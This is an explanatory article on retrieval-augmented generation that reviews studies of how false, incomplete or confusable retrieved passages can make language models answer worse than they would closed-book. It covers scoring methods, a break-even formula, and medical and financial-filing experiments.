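# How errors in retrieved documents amplify hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation

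## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what is a hallucination in it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a search program. The program searches a collection of text for the few pieces that most resemble the question and places them in the model's prompt, and the model then uses them to write its answer. The method suits questions about things the model never saw in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default way to supply a model with such knowledge. RAG also tends to reduce false statements, but when the documents are false, incomplete or about something else, the model may get wrong a question it would have answered correctly without them.

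A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, and answering from that alone is called closed-book answering. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wrote that parametric knowledge is hard to expand or revise, gives little insight into where an answer came from, and may lead models that rely on it to produce "hallucinations". To address these problems, they paired BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters, with a searchable index of Wikipedia that people can read and replace with a newer edition. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this system answered 44.5% of questions exactly right, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters.

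In the same paper, the original RAG system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which none of the fetched passages contained the correct answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this in favour of their method, since a system that can only copy from its passages would score zero on these questions. But the result also suggests that the system answered partly from its weights when the search failed, and there is no reason to think it did so only on the questions it got right.

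### One question through the pipeline

A retriever is the component that scores pieces of text against a query and returns the best-scoring ones. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used. Their paper, *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a sentence about the actor Sala Baker, who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword search would have difficulty finding that sentence because it does not contain the words "bad guy".

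A retrieval-augmented generation system splits its documents into blocks of text, called passages, before it receives any questions. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each. Other systems split text differently. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares passages of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Splitting at a fixed length can interrupt a thought in the middle, and no later step can recover a correct answer that is lost in splitting. The 2026 analysis includes a check on whether the answer survives.

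Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers. A separate encoder does the same for the question. Karpukhin and colleagues trained both encoders on questions paired with passages, adjusting them until a question's vector was closer to the vector of the passage that answers it than to those of other passages. This training lets a question containing "bad guy" match a passage containing "villain".

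The retriever then needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question vector $q$ and the passage vector $p$:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

With two numbers per vector instead of 768, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Karpukhin and colleagues used the dot product alone, which equals the cosine when all vectors have length 1. Both formulas measure a passage's resemblance to the question, not its truth, so a passage that names the wrong villain may score as high as the passage about Sauron.

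The retriever keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever placed a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method. Despite this large gain, for more than a fifth of the questions none of the 20 passages contained the answer.

Many systems add a reranker after retrieval, a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and reorders the retriever's results. The retriever cannot read them together because it encodes the passages before the query arrives. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found that reranking made little difference, but its reranker also used cosine similarity, so it could add little to what the retriever had already computed.

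Finally, the program assembles the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a typical, plain template, with an instruction to answer the question based on "the following context", followed by the top five passages and then the question. The template doesn't tell the model what to do if the context lacks the answer. The model (GPT-5 in that experiment) writes its reply token by token, and each token depends on both the prompt and the trained weights. The finished reply doesn't show whether a given word came from the prompt or the weights.

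A designer fixes the order of the steps in the pipeline just described. Tang and colleagues contrast it with agentic systems, where the model determines whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop. Both kinds of system have much the same underlying components.

### Faithful and true

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on open question answering might not, because it is true. The word first described machine translations unrelated to the original text, then claims in summaries that the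 source did not support, and only later any fluent statement that is factually wrong. The paper proposes that every use of the term should specify a reference world (what counts as true) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree).

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text, or the model's own reasoning. In RAG, an answer can easily contain one type without the other.

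Suppose a user asks, "Which university did the scientist who discovered penicillin graduate from?" and the model answers Oxford. Alexander Fleming actually trained at St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London. If the search returned a passage about his discovery that didn't mention his education, the model guessed to fill the gap. If the passage mentioned St Mary's and the model still answered Oxford, the answer is unsupported despite good passages. If the passage wrongly said Oxford and the model repeated it, the answer is faithful to a false passage. The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, but the fixes differ. The guess calls for a better search or a model that declines to answer, the unsupported answer calls for a model that uses the passages more accurately, and the faithful falsehood calls for a cleaner collection of documents.

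Checking an answer against the documents won't catch an error copied from them, and checking it against the facts won't catch a guess that happens to be right. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) measured how often such guesses occur. They work for the vendor CustomGPT.ai and tested its product alongside two competitors on 1,000 questions, 18 of which had no answer in the supplied documents. Three runs gave each system 54 chances to decline. The system built on Google's Gemini answered 53 times, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. An ordinary accuracy score would give full credit for all 33, although the documents supported none of them. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance.

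Guessing is also common outside products. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, 2026) asked 39 models each question twice, once with sufficient context (text with enough information to support an answer) and once with the key information altered so that the text no longer supported one. Most models erred towards answering. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.6-27B answered in 56.6% of the cases where it should have declined, and declined in 2.1% of the cases where it should have answered. With reasoning off, it answered in 27.9% of the cases where it should have declined.

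Huang and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination in RAG into two groups. Retrieval failure covers badly posed queries, unreliable sources and a weak retriever. The generation bottleneck, as they call it, covers models that are misled by noise, mishandle conflicts between the text and their parametric knowledge, overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt, or stray from what the text supports. False passages therefore count as retrieval failures, while unsupported answers count as generation failures if the passages were good. A guess that fills a gap in the retrieved text doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the search missed the needed information and the model answered anyway.

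Whether errors come mainly from retrieval or from the model's use of the retrieved text depends heavily on the system. *Co-LMLM* (2026) analyzed a small model that looks facts up as it writes and found 45 errors on 100 PopQA questions. In 32 of them the retrieved text lacked the answer, in 12 the model never searched for the right thing, and in only one did it have the answer and misuse it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B with gold passages, which are known to contain the correct answer. In 73% of the cases where the model still failed, it produced text unrelated to the passage. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, it described the peninsula as a large body of water.

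### Keeping score

Most experiments on RAG report exact match (EM), the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer after minor tidying such as removing punctuation. EM is easy to compute, but so strict that it sometimes marks correct answers wrong. When asked for Australia's capital, Qwen2.5-3B replied, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908", which scores zero because the reference answer is just "Canberra". Some researchers reduce the problem by extracting a short final answer from the reply before comparing it with the reference.

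Token-level F1 gives partial credit. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, recall $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the model's, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The Canberra reply has twelve words, not counting articles, and one of them matches. Precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15, which is above zero but still low for a correct answer.

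Neither measure distinguishes a false answer from an admission of ignorance, so careful studies also report the abstention rate, the share of questions the model declines to answer. The three products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted, but their abstention rates ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. Plain accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. To make declining worthwhile, Do Rosario and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. A system with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p-4(1-p)$ if it answers, which is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.8.

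*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question earns a perfect faithfulness score. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a language model to label each reply as correct, abstain or hallucinate, so abstentions count as neither correct answers nor hallucinations. Here "hallucinate" means only that the answer was incorrect.

Six question sets recur in this research, and the systems tested on them usually search Wikipedia. Three of the sets contain multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, usually from different passages.

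- Natural Questions: real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles.
- TriviaQA: trivia questions and answers from the web.
- PopQA: template-generated questions about people, works and places, many of them obscure; it comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022).
- HotpotQA: multi-hop questions, with human labels on the sentences that support each answer.
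- 2WikiMultihopQA: multi-hop questions that its makers generated from structured data and Wikipedia text.
- MuSiQue: multi-hop questions that chain together simpler single-step ones.

Tang and colleagues criticize all six. The evidence for a question is typically a sentence or two, the collection never changes, and the text is older than the models that researchers now test on it. Part of every score therefore reflects what the model learned in training. Running the same questions without retrieval shows roughly how large that part is.

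### "Hallucination on Hallucination"

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, use the phrase "Hallucination on Hallucination" to mean that "erroneous or biased retrieval can mislead generation, compounding hallucinations". The model already tends to state falsehoods, and incomplete, biased or misleading passages amplify that tendency. The paper gives two examples. In the first, the question is about a band, but the search returns a film of the same name, which is called entity confusion. In the second, the search finds accurate information, but the model still answers wrongly because of retrieval noise, meaning retrieved text that does not help answer the question. The researchers propose a debate between several copies of a model as a remedy.

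Papers described this effect before it had a name. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (2022) reports that the performance of Flan-T5, a Google model, fell by 8.7% when it received distracting statements along with all the statements it needed. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023) lists as one cause of factual error that models sometimes "accept and propagate misinformation" from retrieved text. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) comes closest to describing the effect. It includes a manual review of questions that models answered correctly without retrieval and incorrectly with it. For Natural Questions with low-ranked passages, the wrong answer appeared in the retrieved text in 77% of such cases.

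Showing that errors compound requires that last design, because a model that answers wrongly with bad passages might also have been wrong without them (closed-book). The examples of the band and the film do not settle whether retrieval amplified the errors, and in the results Hu and colleagues report, retrieval mostly improved the average scores. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 500 questions from each set, plain retrieval raised exact match from 17.4% to 38.2% on Natural Questions, from 19.2% to 37.6% on PopQA, and by smaller amounts on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. It lowered the score only on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need commonsense reasoning, from 63.2% to 62.6%, a net loss of three questions. An average can rise even if retrieval turns many right answers wrong, as long as it turns more wrong answers right.

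## When does retrieval leave a model more wrong than it was alone?

In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) had Falcon-3-10B, a mid-sized open model, answer 3,600 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, once closed-book and once with five Wikipedia passages. They scored each answer by how close it came in meaning to the reference answer. Retrieval raised the average score on all three sets, but more than 30% of HotpotQA answers scored lower with the passages than without them. Most gains and losses were close to zero, so many of these losses are probably slight changes of wording, and the share of answers that went from right to wrong is likely to be well below 30%.

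### The break-even rate

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often the search succeeds, and on how much the model gains when it does and loses when it doesn't. Let $c$ be the model's closed-book accuracy, $g$ its accuracy with good passages and $b$ its accuracy with bad ones. If the search returns good passages for a share $p$ of the questions, accuracy with retrieval is $pg+(1-p)b$. Retrieval breaks even at the value $p^*$ where this equals $c$:

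$$p^*g+(1-p^*)b=c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^*=\frac{c-b}{g-b}$$

If we use the made-up but plausible values $c=0.60$, $g=0.80$ and $b=0.30$, good passages add 20 percentage points and bad ones subtract 30, so search lowers overall accuracy unless there are at least three successful searches for every two failures. The formula gives the same threshold, $0.30/0.50=0.60$. If the search succeeds on 80% of questions, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, which looks like a clear improvement, but accuracy halves on the 20% of questions where the search fails. If the search succeeds on only 50%, overall accuracy falls to 55%, and the model would do better without search.

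The break-even rate is high for famous subjects and low for obscure ones. In another illustrative example, a model might answer 85% of questions about famous people without retrieval, 90% with good passages and 60% with bad ones. Good passages then add 5 points and bad ones remove 25, so the search must succeed 83% of the time to break even. For obscure people the figures might be 10%, 70% and 5%, so a success rate of 8% is enough. Search may work better for famous subjects because more has been written about them, which would offset part of the difference. The results of Hu and colleagues loosely fit this pattern, since retrieval nearly doubled the low score on PopQA and slightly lowered the much higher one on StrategyQA.

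One simplification matters when applying the formula to real data. It assumes that the model's closed-book accuracy is the same on questions where the search succeeds and on those where it fails. If a subject is obscure, both the search and the model's memory may fail, and then bad passages have fewer right answers to spoil. A version that avoids the assumption compares each group of questions with its own closed-book score. If $G$ is the gain on questions with good passages and $L$ is the loss on questions with bad ones, then

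$$p^*=\frac{L}{L+G}$$

### Evidence from medicine

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed data for such a calculation. The study tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 medical questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered with and without 16 passages from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages and the answers.

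With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions that contained no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a net loss of twelve answers. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a net loss of two, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's loss is more worrying, although the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each expert judged all four answers to a question, so the comparison is fairer than it would seem from the agreement score alone. The safest reading is that retrieval failed to make the answers more accurate, even though people adopt it largely for that purpose.

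The search performed badly. The experts judged only 22% of the passages relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Each question had a list of essential statements, the facts that a correct answer must contain, and the passages supported only 33% of them. The next table shows how often the models' answers included the essential statements without and with retrieval.

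| Where the essential statement was | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a passage the model cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| In a passage the model did not cite | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| In none of the passages | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

For Llama, retrieval added 6.4 points where the model found and cited support, and subtracted 6.5 points where no support existed. Leaving the middle row aside, the break-even rate is 6.5/12.9, or about 50%. For GPT-4o it is 2.1/5.6, or about 38%. The search's actual rate was only 33%, so the formula predicts a loss for both models and a larger one for Llama. The average share of essential statements did fall, by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama. The true break-even rates are probably somewhat higher. The top row overstates the benefit of retrieval because a model is more likely to cite a passage for a statement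 that it includes.

Kim and colleagues also tested both models on five larger sets of medical questions, where they could mark the answers automatically. On the three sets where GPT-4o scored between 86% and 93% closed-book, retrieval lowered its score at every number of passages they tried, from 1 to 32. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, retrieval sometimes raised it. Llama roughly followed the same pattern. With 32 passages, its score rose from 13.6% to 18.0% on MedXpertQA and from 52.8% to 62.0% on MedMCQA, but fell from 67.2% to 63.6% on MedQA. On MMLU, however, where Llama's closed-book score was highest (73.8%), retrieval had mixed effects.

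Improving retrieval should make a system more accurate than its model alone, and for Llama it did. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages, and used the model's first answer as a new search query. With both changes, Llama beat its closed-book score by up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets but nothing on the three where it was already strong.

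Both models date from 2024, and it isn't clear how the result carries over to 2026 models. Newer models contain more factual knowledge, which raises $c$ and makes retrieval harder to justify on questions about settled knowledge. They may also be better at ignoring bad passages, which would raise $b$ and make retrieval easier to justify. For facts that appeared after training, $c$ stays close to zero however good the model is, so almost any working search will help.

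A system can decide question by question whether to retrieve. Dado and colleagues found that this gave better answers than always retrieving, but the benefit of retrieval was hard to predict in advance. Simple statistics about the words in the question barely correlated with it (roughly 0 to 0.1). The best predictor, a trained model, reached correlations between 0.45 and 0.89, but it read the retrieved passages and the finished answers with and without retrieval, so it can only be used after the system has run the search and generated both answers.

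### Passages that stop short

The single number $b$ covers very different kinds of failure. Distracting passages, which lack the answer but lead the model to a wrong one, presumably lower $b$ more than plainly irrelevant text does. Incomplete passages are a difficult case because they are relevant and often entirely true.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. The search returns a passage about high altitudes, where water boils at lower temperatures, "such as 95°C at elevations above 2,000 meters", and the model answers 95°C. Almost any language model can answer 100°C from memory, so the search was unnecessary and caused the error. Another of their examples, the wrong guess about Alexander Fleming's university, may not be amplification, because a model that guesses Oxford with the passage might also guess it without the passage.

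In both cases a relevance score would rate the passage highly. *Sufficient Context*, a study led by Hailey Joren with colleagues at Google, proposes a different test. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The test allows reasoning across several facts, but the text must contain the links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

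The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary for Google's research blog by two of the study's researchers, gives an example, probably by accident. The question is which laboratory had the "room 404" that gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what the error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient. The story about the room is a popular legend, so the sufficient passage is false. But leaving truth out is useful in practice because a system can apply the test while it is running, when nobody knows the right answer.

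To apply the test at scale, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether a context was sufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched them on 81%, but that method only works when a reference answer is available.

The model labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the 500 MuSiQue questions in the study. This is surprisingly high, because MuSiQue supplies 20 passages with every question and the study used only questions that the dataset's makers class as answerable. Some of these labels may be wrong, particularly since the 115 cases used to test the model came from other question sets. The model labelled 77.4% of contexts sufficient for FreshQA, which pairs questions whose answers change over time with hand-picked web pages.

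The leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they already knew the answer or had an even chance on a yes/no question. In other cases the passage supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context said that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. The researchers found such correct answers even after removing the questions that the model could answer closed-book, so incomplete passages can raise accuracy above the closed-book level as well as lower it.

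### Fewer abstentions

Retrieval can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that having any context makes models more confident.

Abstaining less often is not harmful in itself. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where declining is reasonable for a model that can't look anything up. Once the model has pages that answer three-quarters of the questions, it ought to decline far less often. On MuSiQue, retrieval cut Mistral 7B's abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, while its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4% and its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%.

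Retrieval does harm when a model stops abstaining on questions that its passages don't answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The two figures may not cover the same questions. If the second covers only questions with insufficient context, those may be harder, and Gemma may also have answered more than 10.2% of them wrong with no context.

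This could explain only part of the increase. Even if all of Gemma's closed-book errors fell on questions with insufficient context, its closed-book error rate on those questions would be well below 66.1%. If the figures come from MuSiQue, where such questions made up 55.4% of the set, the rate was at most 10.2/55.4, or 18%. The limit is about the same for HotpotQA, which had a similar share of these questions, and 45% for FreshQA, where they made up only 22.6%. The study used no other sets, so in every case the model was wrong much more often with the passages than without them, which is amplification in the strict sense.

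*Sufficient Context* reports that models given insufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain, especially on multi-hop questions. However, its human-labelled cases show the opposite. On the roughly 52 cases labelled insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 50.0% and was wrong on 40.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 53.8% and was wrong on 36.5%, and GPT-4o abstained on 61.5% and was wrong on 15.4%. This sample is small and its questions differ from those behind the larger result, so it doesn't refute that result, but it suggests that the balance between guessing and abstaining depends heavily on the questions. Error rates of 15% to 40% are still serious, and Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3.6-27B show that the problem persists in models released after 2024.

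Declining whenever the context is insufficient would throw away the 35% to 62% of answers that are correct anyway. The researchers instead combined the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was right with a label of sufficient or insufficient context from FLAMe, a cheaper rater than Gemini. They fitted a logistic regression on both signals to predict wrong answers, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk was too high. An operator can move the threshold, for instance to answer fewer questions more reliably in a hospital.

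This kind of selective answering produced a 2% to 10% higher share of correct answers among the questions the model answered than using the model's confidence alone. The largest gains, just over 10%, were for Gemma on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency label added nothing. The method therefore works best with a model that is already right fairly often, and it improves reliability partly by leaving more users without an answer.

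Training a model to say "I don't know" worked much worse. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. The model then abstained on at most about 2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. A system can also search again instead of declining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that keeps searching until it has sufficient context.

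### One true fact out of three

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) claims to have found that adding a little true evidence can make a model's answers worse before more evidence makes them better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 160 MuSiQue questions, each requiring three linked facts, with five retrieved passages plus none, one, two or all three of the correct intermediate facts. Lathkar proposes that a single confirmed fact acts as an anchor, and the model then completes the rest of the chain from memory, fluently and often wrongly.

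The evidence is a measure called Parametric Hallucination Confidence, which rose from 0.613 with no added facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. Lathkar scored how confident each answer sounded, based on hedging phrases and the number of names it contained. A second system, which searches a graph of facts extracted from the documents, then answered the same questions. Lathkar separated the questions on which the graph system scored higher from the rest. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC) for telling these two groups apart by confidence, not a rate of wrong answers as its name might suggest. This AUC is the chance that a random question from the first group has a more confident answer than a random question from the second. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help tell the groups apart.

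This grouping is a poor proxy for whether an answer is correct. It puts questions that both systems get wrong in the same group as questions that the ordinary system gets right. Lathkar also fixed the groups before adding any facts. With one fact in the prompt, the model may correctly answer a question it previously got wrong, but if it sounds confident, that correct answer still raises the measure.

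The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small enough that chance could easily produce it. With 99 questions in one group and 61 in the other, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.045, about the size of the rise. Lathkar reports a very low p-value for 0.656, but it comes from testing whether the value differs from 0.5, not from 0.613. The later fall from 0.656 to 0.536 is nearly three times as large and more believable.

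Lathkar's other results don't settle the matter. The table shows the measure for the same 160 questions under different conditions.

| True facts added | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, second confidence score | Sonnet 4.6, no passages | Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.616 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.589 | 0.534 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.492 | 0.522 | 0.626 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.551 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

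Only the first column peaks at one fact. The second column rescores the same answers with a fuller measure of confidence, which falls at one fact instead of rising. Haiku, a smaller model, peaks at two facts on the first measure, but at one on the fuller measure (0.662, up from 0.614). Lathkar interprets the difference between the models as a sign that weaker models need more facts to anchor on, but with values this noisy, chance would also produce peaks in different places.

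Lathkar derives an "Anchoring Threshold Law" from these results, under which the peak for a chain of $n$ facts comes at $n/3$, rounded down. This predicts a peak at one fact for chains of four, but there the measure fell from 0.672 to 0.649. The law also predicts a rise after the first extra search in systems that search repeatedly, but when Lathkar tested this with GPT-4o, the measure fell from 0.575 to 0.557. A check on 200 new three-fact questions, without any added facts, gave 0.531, which is not significantly above 0.5. The original questions had given 0.702 on the fuller measure. Lathkar attributes the difference to the very short reference answers in the new sample, which make F1 scores noisy.

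Sonnet's answers sounded much less confident with retrieved passages than without them, which runs against the idea that any context makes a model more confident. However, on a scale from 0 to 1, confidence fell less on the questions where the graph system did better (from 0.882 to 0.611) than on the others (from 0.866 to 0.522). If those were the questions where the passages lacked a needed link, the model became more cautious in general but not cautious enough when the link was missing. The reported significance tests cover each fall separately, not the difference between them, so this result also needs to be repeated on more questions.

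Lathkar also proposes adding a notice to the prompt that states how many facts are missing and asks the model to express genuine uncertainty about the missing ones. The paper reports that this lowered the measure at one fact from 0.656 to 0.538. But the first number comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second from GPT-4o, which showed little of the effect even without the notice. The measure also counts hedging phrases, so an instruction to sound uncertain could change the score without preventing any wrong answers. A fair test would give one model the same questions with and without the notice and count its wrong answers each time.

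## Why does the search bring back passages about the wrong thing?

Whether retrieval helps depends on how often the search succeeds. One common failure is entity confusion, in which facts about one person, work, organisation or record end up in an answer about a similar one. The band and the film in the example from Hu and colleagues share a name, but entities with different names can also be confused. A user who asks about the fastest mile probably means a runner, but a passage about a car that covered a mile at record speed matches the words just as well. A film and its sequel usually have the same characters and actors, and a company's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 may have whole paragraphs in common.

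### Why near copies get nearly the same score

A retriever ranks passages by resemblance to the question, and near copies resemble it in almost all the same ways. A simplified model shows how little is left to tell them apart. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of two parts at right angles, one for the topic and one for the year, and that the parts for different years are also at right angles to each other. If the year's part has length $u$ in the question and $v$ in the passage, the cosine scores are

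$$\text{right year: }\sqrt{1-u^2}\,\sqrt{1-v^2}+uv\qquad\text{wrong year: }\sqrt{1-u^2}\,\sqrt{1-v^2}$$

The gap between the right passage's score and the wrong one's is $uv$, the product of two numbers below 1. A question is short, so the year may account for a fair part of its vector, say $u=0.4$. A passage of 100 words may mention the year only once, so $v$ might be just 0.1. The right passage then scores 0.95 and the wrong one 0.91.

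Passages also differ in ways that don't matter to the user. The right year's report may say "net cost" where the question says "spending", while another year's report says "spending" too. If this lowers the right passage's score by more than 0.04, the wrong year ranks first. If such differences in wording are much larger than that gap, the ranking among years is effectively random, and the right report out of 20 reaches the top five only a quarter of the time.

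Splitting documents can remove even this small gap. A long report may give the year only on the cover or at the head of a table, in which case a passage cut from the middle has $v=0$. Karpukhin and colleagues put the article's title at the start of each passage. This helps with Wikipedia articles, whose titles distinguish namesakes ("Michael Jordan (footballer)"), but much less with reports that have the same title every year.

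Keyword search can do better than vector search on unusual names, because BM25 gives more weight to rare words, while vector search can confuse such a name with similar ones. But the name doesn't help tell apart two subjects that share it. Years are also unreliable search terms for financial reports, which usually print the previous year's figures beside the current ones, so "2022" appears in the reports for both 2022 and 2023.

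The annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are hard for both methods because they follow a rigid template and reuse language across companies and years. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) note in *FinRank* that similar facts recur in different sections of one filing, in one firm's filings from different years, and in the filings of comparable firms. An answer can therefore have the right number but rest on the wrong evidence. Their test requires a system to find the evidence for the intended company, period and context, because scoring the answer alone would not detect this error.

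### The right statement among similar ones

Entity confusion can occur in the search, in the model's reading of the results, or in both. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. The AI vendor Seekr tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, under three conditions.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
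| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement plus similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The prompt contains the correct statement in both the first and second rows, and only the text around it changes. Llama still lost 10 points from the first row to the second, and Qwen lost 5. Seekr used attribution, which traces the source that shaped an answer, and found that the models sometimes relied on a different, plausible statement even when they had the right one.

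These results come from a small number of questions. Llama's right answers fell from 76 to 68, and Qwen's from 74 to 70. Even if no answer changed from wrong to right, chance would produce a split as lopsided as Qwen's about one time in eight. For Llama the figure would be under 1%. Both models got worse, which is some further evidence of a real effect, but its size is very uncertain.

The search did far more damage. Of Llama's total fall of 57.9 points, 47.9 came between the second and third rows, as did 57.1 of Qwen's 62.1. The comparison isn't exact, because the third row leaves out questions that the models declined, but Seekr also attributes most of the gap to retrieval of the wrong record. For a rough estimate of how often the search found the correct statement, suppose a model could be right only when it was given that statement, and was then right as often as in the second row. Llama's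 score of 37.1% would then mean that the search found the correct statement for about 44% of the questions Llama answered. The equivalent figure for Qwen is about 35%.

Seekr sells AI systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary accuracy scores miss this kind of error. It also chose unusually similar documents, tested two models from 2024, and doesn't claim to have found a universal error rate. The study had no closed-book condition, so it can't show amplification in the strict sense. Without the statements, the models would probably have answered wrongly or declined, since few models can reproduce old Treasury figures from training alone. Still, the similar documents caused Llama's 10-point drop, because adding the other years' statements was the only change.

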